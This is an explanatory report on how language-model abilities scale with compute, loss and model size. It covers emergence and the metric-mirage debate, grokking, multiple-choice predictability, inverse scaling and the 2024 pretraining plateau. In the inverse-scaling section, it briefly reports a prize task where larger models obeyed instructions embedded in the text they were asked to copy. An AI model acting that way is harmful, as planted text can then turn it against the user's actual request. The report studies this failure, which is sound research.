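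With enough bends, the formula can match any smooth curve, so a close fit is weak evidence for it. Caballero and colleagues tested it on larger scales left out of the fit. Among five formulas, it gave the best predictions on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks, while the runners-up led on 14% and 10%. However, the fitting data generally included the region around a bend.

In an experiment with four-digit addition, error began to fall much faster at around 415 training examples. Extrapolating the curve accurately required results from training sets of at least 720 examples, even though each point was an average of more than 1,000 runs. In a simulation without noise, it still required data up to 415 examples.

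The formula shows why. Suppose c₁ = 1 and the largest experiment is at half the scale of the bend. A wide bend (f₁ = 1) has already lowered y − a by a third at that point. A sharp bend (f₁ = 0.1) has lowered it by only 0.01%, which ordinary variation between runs would hide, yet at twice the scale of the bend it has cut y − a in half. Caballero and colleagues concluded that no existing method can extrapolate beyond a sharp bend that lies far enough past the data. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) criticizes single best-fit curves, including this one, on the related ground that such extrapolations are inherently uncertain.

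### How much of this reaches large language models

Large language models usually train under conditions that should prevent double descent. The peak in test error requires a model that can almost fit its training data. Chinchilla had 20 training tokens per parameter, so it was 20 times too small for an exact fit even if that takes only one parameter per token, which is a very low estimate. Developers also tend to use each passage about once. A model's loss on a passage it hasn't yet trained on is in effect a test loss, so training loss is unlikely to fall while test loss rises. This is an inference from where the peak occurs in small networks, and it would be weaker for models trained many times on the same text.

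Developers may repeat training data more often as they run short of good text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that grokking could then matter, because a model trained for much longer on the same data might go from memorising it to learning a general solution. The evidence comes mainly from small artificial tasks, and Power and colleagues noted that the effect is much weaker on natural data.

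Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in a language model with 7 billion parameters, trained on about one pass through its text. They compared ten saved versions of the model on mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge. Loss levelled off at different times for different groups of text. Scores on related test questions improved later, and the delay was longer for harder material. There was therefore no single moment at which the model began to generalise.

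This is a looser kind of grokking than in the arithmetic experiments. Li and colleagues counted a text as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stayed low, even if the model had not yet trained on that text. They also concentrated on questions that the model answered correctly by the end, which makes a late improvement easier to find. But they did find that the model changed internally during the delay. It sends each token through only a few of its many parts, and the routes for different texts kept becoming more alike after the loss had levelled off. They propose tracking these routes to monitor progress during training, although their own test for memorised text relied on the finished model.

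## Abilities that appear suddenly, and whether the metric creates the jump

Grokking is a late jump within a single training run. Researchers have also reported jumps between language models of different sizes, where several small models all score at chance on a task and a larger one does much better. Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and argued that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

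One example is adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero as training compute grew by several powers of ten, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations, with the 13-billion-parameter model. The scores of Google's LaMDA models didn't rise until about 10^23 operations.

Another example is Word in Context, a test in which the model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Guessing scores 50%, and the largest versions of GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better when given one worked example. GPT-3's developers suspected the network's design or its training objective, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the usual design and beat chance after training with 2.5 × 10^24 operations, about eight times GPT-3's compute, so a forecaster who had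 taken the earlier scores as a limit of the design would have been wrong.

The scale at which an ability appears also depends on how the model is built and trained. BIG-Bench is a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 of them where GPT-3 and LaMDA did not, though each had more than twice as many parameters. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and changes to the network as likely reasons.

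### How an all-or-nothing score can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right independently with probability p. The whole answer is right with probability p^10, while the average number of wrong tokens is 10 × (1 − p).

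| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

If a model's errors on a ten-token answer are independent, raising its per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three wrong tokens on average but brings the share of perfect answers to only 11%. Raising accuracy further to 0.90 removes one more wrong token on average and roughly triples that share.

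Per-token accuracy is e^(−loss), so the chance of a perfect ten-token answer is e^(−10 × loss). Halving the loss replaces this chance with its square root. Starting from 0.01%, successive halvings give roughly 1%, 10%, 32%, 56%, 75% and 87%. If the loss on these tokens follows a power law without a floor, each halving requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Plotted against compute on a logarithmic axis, the chance of a perfect answer then stays nearly flat, climbs steeply and levels off.

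The climb looks sudden only if the loss on the task's own tokens falls quickly. In the plot by Kaplan and colleagues, halving the average pretraining loss took about a million times as much compute. The climb from 1% to 56% requires three halvings, so at that rate it would look gradual. The metric can sharpen a rise, but the model must still improve much faster on arithmetic than on text in general.

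Testing with few questions and few model sizes makes the rise look sharper still. At a per-token accuracy of 0.50, a model gives one perfect answer in about 1,000, so it will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions. Only four sizes of GPT-3 were available to outside researchers in early 2023, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. A steep but continuous rise between those two sizes would look like a jump.

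Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo checked these predictions on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They kept the models' answers and changed only the scoring, from exact match to the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct each answer. The jump became a smooth improvement. They then generated more test questions and found that even the small models gave exactly right answers more often than chance. They acknowledge that real errors are not independent, but accuracy still fell with answer length roughly as predicted.

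### The BIG-Bench count and the vision experiments

If jumps reflect changes in the models, they should show up under most reasonable metrics. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo therefore counted how many of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics produced them. An automatic measure of abruptness found jumps under at most five. Jason Wei's hand-labelled list of emergent abilities included only four metrics, and exact string match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the option the model gives the highest probability is correct and 0 otherwise. The 92% is weaker evidence than it looks unless we know what share of all BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics, because metrics used in more tasks will show more jumps whatever the cause.

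Chance may also have produced some of the reported jumps. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, scored with about 40 metrics across about ten model families, so researchers had tens of thousands of combinations in which to find a jump.

The team also deliberately created jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported them. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and then rebuild it, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the pictures whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the same networks appeared to gain the ability to rebuild pictures suddenly. In another experiment, the accuracy of transformers at classifying handwritten characters rose smoothly, but a jump appeared when the team gave credit only for getting every character in a short sequence right.

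These experiments show that a metric can make a smoothly improving network appear to jump, but not that every jump in language models comes from the metric. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo explicitly leave open the possibility that some emergent abilities are real.

### When the whole answer has to be right

The sum of 250 and 130 is 380. If each digit is a token, 381 and 980 are both one token away from that answer, so token edit distance scores them equally, even though 980 is off by 600 and neither is any use to a person who needs the correct sum. In a blog post on emergence, Niroula repeats Wei's point that exactness matters in arithmetic and adds that most problems people care about are non-linear functions of the error per token.

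For these uses, the exact-match score is the more relevant measurement, and its jump reflects a change in what people can do with the model. The smoother measure helps explain the jump and might help predict it, but the model's usefulness still increases just as suddenly.

### Jumps that survive smoother metrics

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the metric objection. They measured loss on six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved even among small models whose scores were still flat. But they considered the objection incomplete, because strict scoring of the final answer can't explain why the intermediate steps of a solution also suddenly become better than random.

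In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked for jumps in ability as pretraining loss fell, rather than as model size grew. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on twelve datasets. Models with equal loss had about equal scores, whatever their size. On eight datasets, scores improved steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2.

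They then rescored the exams with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct answer also stayed flat until the same threshold. The other metric was the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had used it to make jumps in LaMDA disappear. In Du and colleagues' models it did improve before the threshold, but only towards the value for blind guessing. With four options, a model that gives each one 25% scores

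(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

and a model that is certain of a wrong answer scores 2. A weak model can therefore improve its Brier score just by becoming less confident, without learning any answers. A smooth curve on a continuous metric is not always a curve of growing ability.

Scores rose gradually below a loss of 2.2, so Du and colleagues found a bend more than a vertical jump. It would still have defeated a forecaster, because models above the threshold gave no sign of how soon improvement would begin. Their formula also shows how much depends on locating the threshold exactly. If loss falls with model size N as L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the floor, a model reaches a threshold η at

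N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

With the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.35, reaching a loss threshold 0.3 above the floor requires a model about 2.3 times as large as reaching one 0.4 above it.

The figure of 2.2 applies only to this collection of text and this way of splitting it into tokens, so nobody can use it to infer the abilities of another developer's model from that model's loss. Du and colleagues also warn that further thresholds might not appear in larger models.

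Some tasks have a threshold under any metric. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. The task is artificial, but real tasks that require many steps in sequence could have a similar minimum.

Luck in training can also produce jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models of the same size with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. On tasks with inputs longer than those in training, the models split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. Depending on the seed, scores either jumped or improved smoothly as model size increased. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) confirms this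 randomness in Pythia, a family of openly published language models, and finds that the training step at which an ability appears also varies randomly. By patching a few attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, the researchers could produce an ability before it arose naturally.

A developer who can afford only one large run at each size can't tell whether a sudden improvement comes from crossing a threshold in scale or from a lucky random seed. Average performance over many seeds might rise gradually as a larger share of runs succeed, but the developer must decide whether to release the one model it trained. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, since researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the losses on single examples and in networks' internal representations.

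### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

A smooth measure can also lose its predictable link to scale on the way to a test score. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced this loss step by step in five model families and twelve multiple-choice tests. For each question, they measured how closely the result followed training compute, then counted the questions with a correlation above 0.75. These are the results on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions:

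| Step | What the researcher calculates | Questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct answer, out of everything it could write | about 90% |
| 2 | The probability itself | about 90%, because the ranking of models is the same |
| 3 | The correct answer's share of the probability given to the listed options | about 40% |
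| 4 | Accuracy: whether the correct option has the largest share | lower still |

The problem begins at step 3, where the wrong options enter the calculation. A model that gives the correct answer a 40% share is right if the three wrong options have 20% each, but wrong if one of them has the remaining 60%. Below 50%, the correct answer's share alone doesn't determine whether the model is right.

An invented question with four options shows how steady improvement can look erratic:

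| Model | Correct option | Strongest wrong option | Other two together | Correct option's share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 50% | Right |
| Medium | 2% | 3% | 1% | 33% | Wrong |
| Large | 4% | 3% | 1% | 50% | Right |

The probability of the correct option doubles from each model to the next, a trend a forecaster could easily extend. But the larger models also assign more probability to the wrong options, and the medium model answers incorrectly because it gives one of them a higher probability than the correct option. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that in real models, too, the probability of the wrong options usually rises with compute, and that it can vary by several powers of ten for a given probability of the correct option.

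Replacing accuracy with the Brier score did not restore the link, since that score also depends on the probabilities given to the wrong options. This qualifies the advice in Schaeffer's earlier paper that continuous metrics are probably better for forecasting, because a continuous score can still be hard to predict if it depends on quantities that nobody has modelled.

The team argues that these fluctuations don't cancel out when averaged over a test. It suggests fitting a separate scaling curve to every wrong option of every question, but leaves open whether such curves would extrapolate accurately. Krajewski and colleagues' accurate benchmark forecasts suggest that the problem is manageable when the training recipe stays fixed and the extrapolation is short. There is no similar record of accurate forecasts across different recipes or for individual questions.

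### A smooth total made of sudden gains

Loss can fall smoothly even if a model learns everything it knows in sudden steps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that predicting text requires many separate skills and facts, called quanta, each of which a model either has or lacks. They also suppose that some quanta are useful far more often than others, and that models learn the most useful ones first.

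Their remaining assumption concerns how often text calls for each skill. If the k-th most common skill is useful with a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)), a model that has learned the first n skills has a loss of about

L = a + c × n^(−α)

where a is the loss that remains when the model has every skill, and c is a constant. This is a power law with a floor, the same shape as the fitted laws for pretraining loss. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the loss follows a power law in parameters.

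With α = 1, the second skill is a quarter as common as the first, the third a ninth, and so on. The table shows such a model as its size doubles three times. Test A requires only skill 10, while test B has equal numbers of questions on skills 3, 6 and 12.

| Skills learned | Reducible loss left, as a share of the total at the start | Score on test A | Score on test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 0% | 0% |
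| 4 | 13% | 0% | 33% |
| 8 | 7% | 0% | 67% |
| 16 | 4% | 100% | 100% |

The loss falls by a little under half each time. Test A jumps from zero to a perfect score when the model learns skill 10, but that skill only reduces the remaining loss from 6.4% to 5.8%, which is too small a change to notice on the loss curve. Test B improves steadily because the model learns the skills it requires at different sizes. If every question on test B required all three skills, the score would stay at zero until the model learned skill 12, so all-or-nothing scoring can also create a jump.

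Michaud and colleagues built a dataset with this structure, using 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd number of ones. The loss on each subtask stayed level for a while and then dropped, generally earlier for common subtasks than for rare ones. The average loss over all 500 fell smoothly, close to the predicted power law.

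Real language models fit the theory less neatly. In Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most tokens it fell across several. The theory can explain this if most tokens draw on many skills, though Michaud and colleagues concede that a process that is smooth throughout might be a simpler explanation. They also tried to find the skills by grouping 10,000 tokens by how each would adjust the smallest model's weights. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The groups' sizes fell off with a slope of about −1.24. The theory predicted −1.08, and the uncertainty was at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but is only a weak test of it.

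If the theory is right, when a skill appears depends on how often the training text uses it. In one version, a model learns a skill once it has seen a fixed number of relevant examples, so a skill that is half as common requires twice as much text. Developers can then make a skill appear earlier by changing the data mixture, which changes the amount of compute the skill requires. Beren, a researcher who trains such models, wrote in August 2026 that web text contains so much gossip and forum chat that a model needs enormous scale to learn advanced mathematics from it, whereas much smaller models can learn the same material from a curated dataset. Beren presents this as practical experience, not a measured law, but it would explain how PaLM could do tasks that larger models could not.

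### Choosing the measure in advance

Gwern, who wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis*, proposed an informal version of this idea in 2021, suggesting that the loss curve is smooth because hundreds or thousands of S-curves and sudden breakthroughs average out. Gwern complained that forecasters then treated the average as if it answered the questions people cared about. They could extend the curve to predict the next loss value and the cost of reaching it, but not the loss at which a model could break into computers, or which ability would appear next. People who expected gradual progress replied that researchers do study how loss relates to particular tasks, and that anyone who predicts jumps should name a measurable one beforehand and bet on it.

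Later work supports part of each position. Many reported jumps have a smoother measure that often improves well before the headline score does. This helps developers who already know which ability to watch, and it removes much of the reason to think that such abilities arise without gradual progress. But researchers usually found the smoother measure after seeing the jump, as Nanda and colleagues did with grokking.

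Anyone forecasting GPT-3's arithmetic from smaller models would have had to think of testing arithmetic, score it token by token and use enough questions to detect rare successes. They would also have had to know how accurate each token must be for a calculator to be useful, which scaling curves don't show. For the exam questions that Du and colleagues used, even the probability of the correct answer would have stayed flat until the threshold.

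In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei adds that developers train a model only to predict the next word, without specifying which abilities it will acquire, and that nobody has tested all possible tasks. A better metric can't help developers anticipate an ability that nobody has written a test for.

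## Forty-six tasks, of which eighteen scaled predictably

For abilities that do have a test, we can ask how often the scores follow a curve that can be extrapolated. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho took a full set of tasks from an earlier project and counted how many scaled predictably. A collection of striking jumps wouldn't show this proportion, because researchers report jumps when they notice them.

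The data came from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, for which Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three large text collections. They had 46 tasks available, but they fitted their law to the average error on only 17 of them, those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters beat chance by ten percentage points. The law relates error to the loss L:

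error = ε − k·e^(−γL)

Here ε, k and γ are fitted constants. Using about a twentieth of the compute, the team predicted the average error of its 6.9-billion-parameter models to within 0.05%, 0.14% or 2.94% of the true value, depending on the training text. Predictions for single tasks were much less accurate. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short description, they missed the true error by 26% to 82%. The accuracy for the average also depended on including a 1.4-billion-parameter model that took a lot of compute to train. When the team left it out of the fit, the 0.05% gap grew to 10.64%.

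### Six kinds of curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho plotted accuracy against loss for all 46 tasks, fitted the same formula to each, and sorted the tasks by how their curves looked. They defined the groups informally because they thought people who disagree about particular curves would also disagree about formal criteria. The scores in this table are invented to illustrate each group.

| Group | Definition | Invented scores (%) as the loss falls |
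|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Rises without much scatter around the trend | 30, 38, 45, 51, 56 |
| Inverse | Falls as the loss improves | 50, 46, 41, 37, 33 |
| Nonmonotonic | Switches between rising and falling | 30, 38, 33, 29, 37 |
| Noisy | Rises, but with a lot of scatter | 30, 44, 35, 55, 47 |
| Trendless | Flat, or too scattered to show a trend | 25, 27, 24, 26, 25 |
| Breakthrough | Flat, then a sudden rise, then flat again | 25, 25, 26, 60, 61 |

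Eighteen tasks, or 39%, scaled predictably. The other 28 fell into the remaining five groups. One of the nonmonotonic tasks was CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. It was also among the 17 tasks Gadre and colleagues had selected, so a score well above chance doesn't guarantee a smooth curve.

The 39% of tasks counted as predictable are those where the formula fits all the points in hindsight. A forecaster who had only the first half of the points might still have predicted the rest wrongly. On the other hand, a breakthrough curve is close to a sigmoid, so a different formula could describe it, although early points would give little indication of where it rises. The models were also small. The largest run used less than 2% of Chinchilla's compute, and on hard tests such as MMLU the models scored close to chance, where no trend could show. With larger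 models, some of the trendless tasks might move into another group, so 39% is not an estimate of the share of all AI abilities that are predictable.

### The same task with a different curve

A task can move from one group to another. Lourie, Hu and Cho first changed only the text used to measure loss. They compared models trained on C4, a collection of filtered English web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture that includes code.

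| Task | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on program code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Both groups of models lie on one curve | C4 models look much better at a given loss |
| CoQA (questions about a conversation) | RedPajama models look better | C4 models look better |

Both columns show the same models with the same scores, but at different positions on the horizontal axis. This is probably because models trained on C4 have seen little code and predict it badly, so their loss is higher for the same scores when it is measured on code. Whether one training dataset appears to give more ability than another for the same loss therefore depends on which text is used to measure the loss.

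They then compared ten tasks that a second project had also tested on 200 saved models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters. Three of the ten showed clearly different trends. CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in the first project but followed a clean curve in the second. The projects differed in network details, prompts and question formats, and the first offered fewer answer options for CommonsenseQA. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, showed a trend in the first project, whose models covered a wider range of losses, but looked trendless in the second. MMLU performance rose in both, but the curves differed in shape and noise.

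The BoolQ case is easy to explain, because a short stretch of a noisy curve often looks flat. The CommonsenseQA case is more troubling for forecasters, because the two projects trained their models on some of the same text and nominally used the same test. Lourie, Hu and Cho limit their conclusion to current practice and say that better measurement could remove some of the irregularity.

### Why a better predictor of text can score worse

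Of the six groups, inverse scaling conflicts most directly with the idea that lower loss means more ability. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks that show the effect. They received 99 submissions and tested them on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind whose training compute ranged from about 10^18 to 10^23 operations. Eleven tasks won third prizes of $5,000 each, and none met the standard for a larger prize.

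The organisers paid people to check the answers, who agreed with the answer key on at least 98% of the questions sampled from each winning task. The check matters because a test with a wrong answer key would also show inverse scaling. Lourie, Hu and Cho, for example, left a benchmark called SIQA out of their analysis because the software that Gadre and colleagues used had wrong answers for it.

McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes:

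| Cause | Example | How larger models go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Strong memory of training text | End "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy" | They know the saying better and choose "fonder" |
| Imitation of human errors | If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog. Does it follow that he has no pet? | They answer no, a mistake that people often make too |
| An easier task inside the real one | A beagle is not a type of what: dog or pigeon? | They know that a beagle is a dog and miss the "not" |
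| Misleading examples in the prompt | Decide whether a bet was worth taking, after examples in which every good bet won | They judge the new bet by its result instead of its odds |

The evidence for some of these is weaker than the curves make it look. The right answer in the pet task was always "yes", so a model that came to prefer "no" for this kind of question would drop from 100% to zero at once, regardless of how well it understood logic.

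The beagle example shows how growing ability can lower a score. Suppose that a model knows the relevant fact with probability p and, when it knows the fact, notices the "not" with probability q. When it doesn't know the fact, it guesses between the two options. Its accuracy is

(1 − p)/2 + p·q = 1/2 + p·(q − 1/2)

While q is below one half, learning more facts lowers the score. With invented values:

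| Model | Knows the fact (p) | Notices the "not" (q) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 0% | 45% |
| Medium | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Large | 90% | 40% | 41% |
| Very large | 98% | 90% | 89% |

Both skills improve at every step, but the score falls before it rises. A forecaster who had results only for the small and medium models would wrongly predict that the score would keep falling.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, found a similar pattern when they tried all eleven prize tasks on PaLM, whose largest version had used about 4.5 times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Scores on six tasks fell and then rose, scores on four kept falling, and scores on one rose throughout. The team suggested that medium-sized models do the easier task instead of the intended one and that large models learn to ignore it, but did not test this.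 Even where scores fell and then rose, the largest PaLM did no better than the smallest on several tasks. With one solved example in the prompt, the four curves that had kept falling became U-shaped or flat.

McKenzie and colleagues later found that GPT-4 was almost perfect on the pet task but below chance on altered sayings. Another prize task asked models to copy or capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. Models improved at this up to about 10^21 operations, then got worse, apparently because larger models had become good enough at following instructions to obey those in the sentences.

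Opposite trends within a test can also cancel out in the total score. Wu and Lo (2024) sorted test questions by difficulty and found that scores on hard questions fell and then rose with scale, while scores on easy questions rose, fell, and then rose steadily. At first the two groups offset each other and the total stayed flat. The total rose sharply once scores on the easy questions began their second rise. A total that shows no trend, or that later seems to show a breakthrough, may therefore combine two sets of scores that were changing throughout.

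### When short answers restore the larger model's lead

The prize tasks were designed to make models fail. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) looked for inverse scaling in ordinary benchmarks, testing 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters outperformed models with at least 70 billion by an average of 28 percentage points.

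Hakim suspected that the larger models made mistakes because their answers were too long, and gave seven models the 115 problems again with a word limit, such as 50 words for mathematics. The four larger models' accuracy rose by 26 points, while the three smaller models' fell by 3.

| Problems | Small models' lead with ordinary prompts | Small models' lead with short answers |
|---|---|---|
| All inverse problems | 44.2 points | 14.8 points |
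| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.1 points | −7.7 points |
| MMLU science and mathematics questions | 27.3 points | −15.9 points |
| BoolQ | 23.5 points | 24.3 points |

A negative number means the larger models did better. On two benchmarks the order reversed, so at least some inverse scaling depends on the prompt rather than on a missing ability. But the experiment probably overstates the effect, because Hakim chose problems that large models had failed, and some of those failures would disappear under almost any change of wording. A reworded prompt with no word limit would have shown how many, but the experiment didn't include one.

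*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents other tasks, built so that accuracy falls as a model uses more compute to think about its answer.

### Does the last gain predict the next?

*Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 blog post, found that a task's gain in one generation of models was little help in predicting its gain in the next. It compared each task's gain between a small version of DeepMind's Gopher and the 7-billion-parameter version with its gain from 7 billion to 280 billion parameters. The correlation was about zero on both BIG-bench and MMLU. Gains from Gopher to Chinchilla were no easier to predict. In PaLM, the gain from 8 to 62 billion parameters explained 4% of the variation in the gain from 62 to 540 billion.

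Gwern objected that the data were too noisy to show a pattern. Many tasks have few questions, a retrained model would get somewhat different scores, and percentages compress differences near zero and 100. Comparing two gains across three models also provides much less evidence than the number of tasks suggests. The author repeated the Gopher analysis on a scale that expands the extremes and still found no correlation. The author also replied that noise should make the correlation negative, because if the middle model scores too high on a task by chance, the gain from the smallest model looks too large and the gain to the largest looks too small.

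A short calculation shows how far this reply goes. Suppose that each task improves at its own steady rate, that these rates have variance τ² across tasks, and that every measured score has a random error with variance σ². The correlation between successive gains is then

(τ² − σ²)/(τ² + 2σ²)

The correlation is 1 with no noise, −0.5 with only noise, and zero when the two variances are equal. The author thought it unlikely that the two effects would cancel every time, but they don't have to cancel exactly. A correlation measured on 62 tasks can easily be off by 0.25 in either direction, so any ratio of τ² to σ² between about 0.4 and 2 could give a correlation indistinguishable from zero.

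So noise may still be hiding real differences between tasks. The reply does rule out the simplest version of the objection, that the scores are almost pure noise. That version fits only the smallest Gopher models, whose gains correlated negatively. S-shaped curves would weaken the correlation further, because a task with a large recent gain could be halfway up its curve or nearly at the top. The test is good evidence against forecasting single tasks from their latest gain, but it is much less informative about methods that fit a whole curve to results from many models.

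### The case that scores can be forecast

Such methods have done well. Krajewski and colleagues, whose two-point average error on twelve benchmarks came up earlier, first rescale accuracy so that chance counts as zero:

Q′ = (Q − Q_chance)/(1 − Q_chance)

Corrected for chance, a score of 40% on a four-option test becomes 20%. Their power law in training compute, −ln Q′ = A/C^α, has only two constants to fit for each benchmark, A and α, so it has little room to fit noise. Forecasts that predicted the loss first, and then accuracy from the loss, had errors about three times as large. The formula also fitted well when the team trained on C4 instead of its usual mixture, at least for the eight benchmarks on which those models were clearly above chance. On HellaSwag, where Gadre and colleagues' forecasts had failed badly, the direct forecast was off by three percentage points.

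Forecasts have also worked across larger differences in compute. Krajewski and colleagues cite OpenAI's extrapolation of GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from runs that used a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI noted that performance on individual problems could still get worse with scale while the overall pass rate improved smoothly.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces fixed formulas with a small network that forecasts the scores of larger ones. Hu, Pan and colleagues trained it on 9,504 score histories from 144 training runs. It predicts the scores for the last 80% of a new run from the scores in the first 20% and the probabilities that the model gives to 256,000 separate pieces of text. Across 66 tasks the average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for an S-curve fitted to each task, even though the S-curves were given the true future loss. The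 forecaster also gives a range for each prediction, and ranges meant to contain 80% of the real scores contained 77.6%.

Hu, Lourie and Cho worked on both this forecaster and the 46-task count, and the two results are consistent. If tasks follow many kinds of curve, a single formula will fail on most of them, while a method trained on thousands of examples can recognise more of the shapes.

The remaining evidence concerns loss and ability. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared over 6,000 saved models to find out what determines a model's test performance at a given pretraining loss. They related the two by a shifted power law:

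L_test = K·(L_train − E_train)^κ + E_test

The E terms are the floors of the two losses, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the training text moved the curve substantially, changing the tokeniser moved it slightly, and changing the model size or optimiser hardly moved it. Even replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different kind of network, made little difference. Two models trained on the same text to the same loss should therefore perform about equally well on the same test, however they were built.

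This explains why Lourie, Hu and Cho saw curves separate and swap places when they compared models trained on different text. It doesn't make scores predictable, because L_test is the loss on the correct answer, not accuracy. On the science questions of ARC Challenge, Mamba never beat chance, yet its test loss followed the law closely. Lourie and colleagues note that loss corresponds to ability even when nobody could have predicted what those abilities would be. A developer can therefore use this correspondence to choose between two network designs without knowing what either can do at full scale.

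### How much the two sides disagree

Most of the disagreement disappears when the studies are set side by side.

| Study | Tasks | How far beyond the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lourie, Hu and Cho | 46, including many near chance | Not at all: the fit uses every point | 18 follow the formula |
| Gadre and colleagues | The average of 17 selected tasks | About 20 times the compute | Error within 3% of the true value |
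| Krajewski and colleagues | 12 benchmarks, using only runs at least 5 points above chance | Up to 6.7 times the compute | Off by 2 points on average |
| Hu and colleagues | 66 | The rest of the same run, up to 5 times the compute | Off by 2 points on average |

The successful forecasts keep the training recipe fixed and cover either tasks on which models had already begun to improve or an average that smooths out variation in single tasks. The 46-task count also includes tasks on which small models had not yet started to improve. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work. They report that fits become fragile below a compute threshold that varies by task, and that models trained only on C4 stayed at chance in code and mathematics. Someone trying to predict when a model will first manage a task has no runs above the threshold to fit.

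The studies differ on how much of the irregularity comes from the tasks themselves. One forecasting method failed on HellaSwag while two others gave good results, so a failed fit can result from the method or the choice of models. CommonsenseQA changed groups when the test format changed. Some of the 28 irregular tasks would probably become predictable with better measurements. The prize tasks are different because their curves reversed direction in models that the organisers had measured with some care, and a smooth curve fitted to the smaller models would have predicted the wrong direction.

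An error of two points is small for a developer checking that a large run is on course, but large for one choosing between two training recipes whose final scores differ by one point. When Hu and colleagues used their forecaster to pick the better of two competing models from early results, it was right 76.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

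## Reasoning models and the reported slowdown of 2024

The successful forecasts of task scores were for models trained with the same recipe. OpenAI changed its recipe in 2024, around the time insiders began saying the old one no longer produced worthwhile gains.

### Reports of a plateau

In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the best-known believers in scale, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that researchers at the main AI companies had run into delays and disappointing results while trying to beat GPT-4. OpenAI employees told The Information, a technology news site, that an unreleased model called Orion was better than GPT-4, but that the gain was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and that Orion might be no better than earlier models at programming. Employees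 and outside researchers blamed a shortage of good text, and synthetic training data that made new models resemble old ones.

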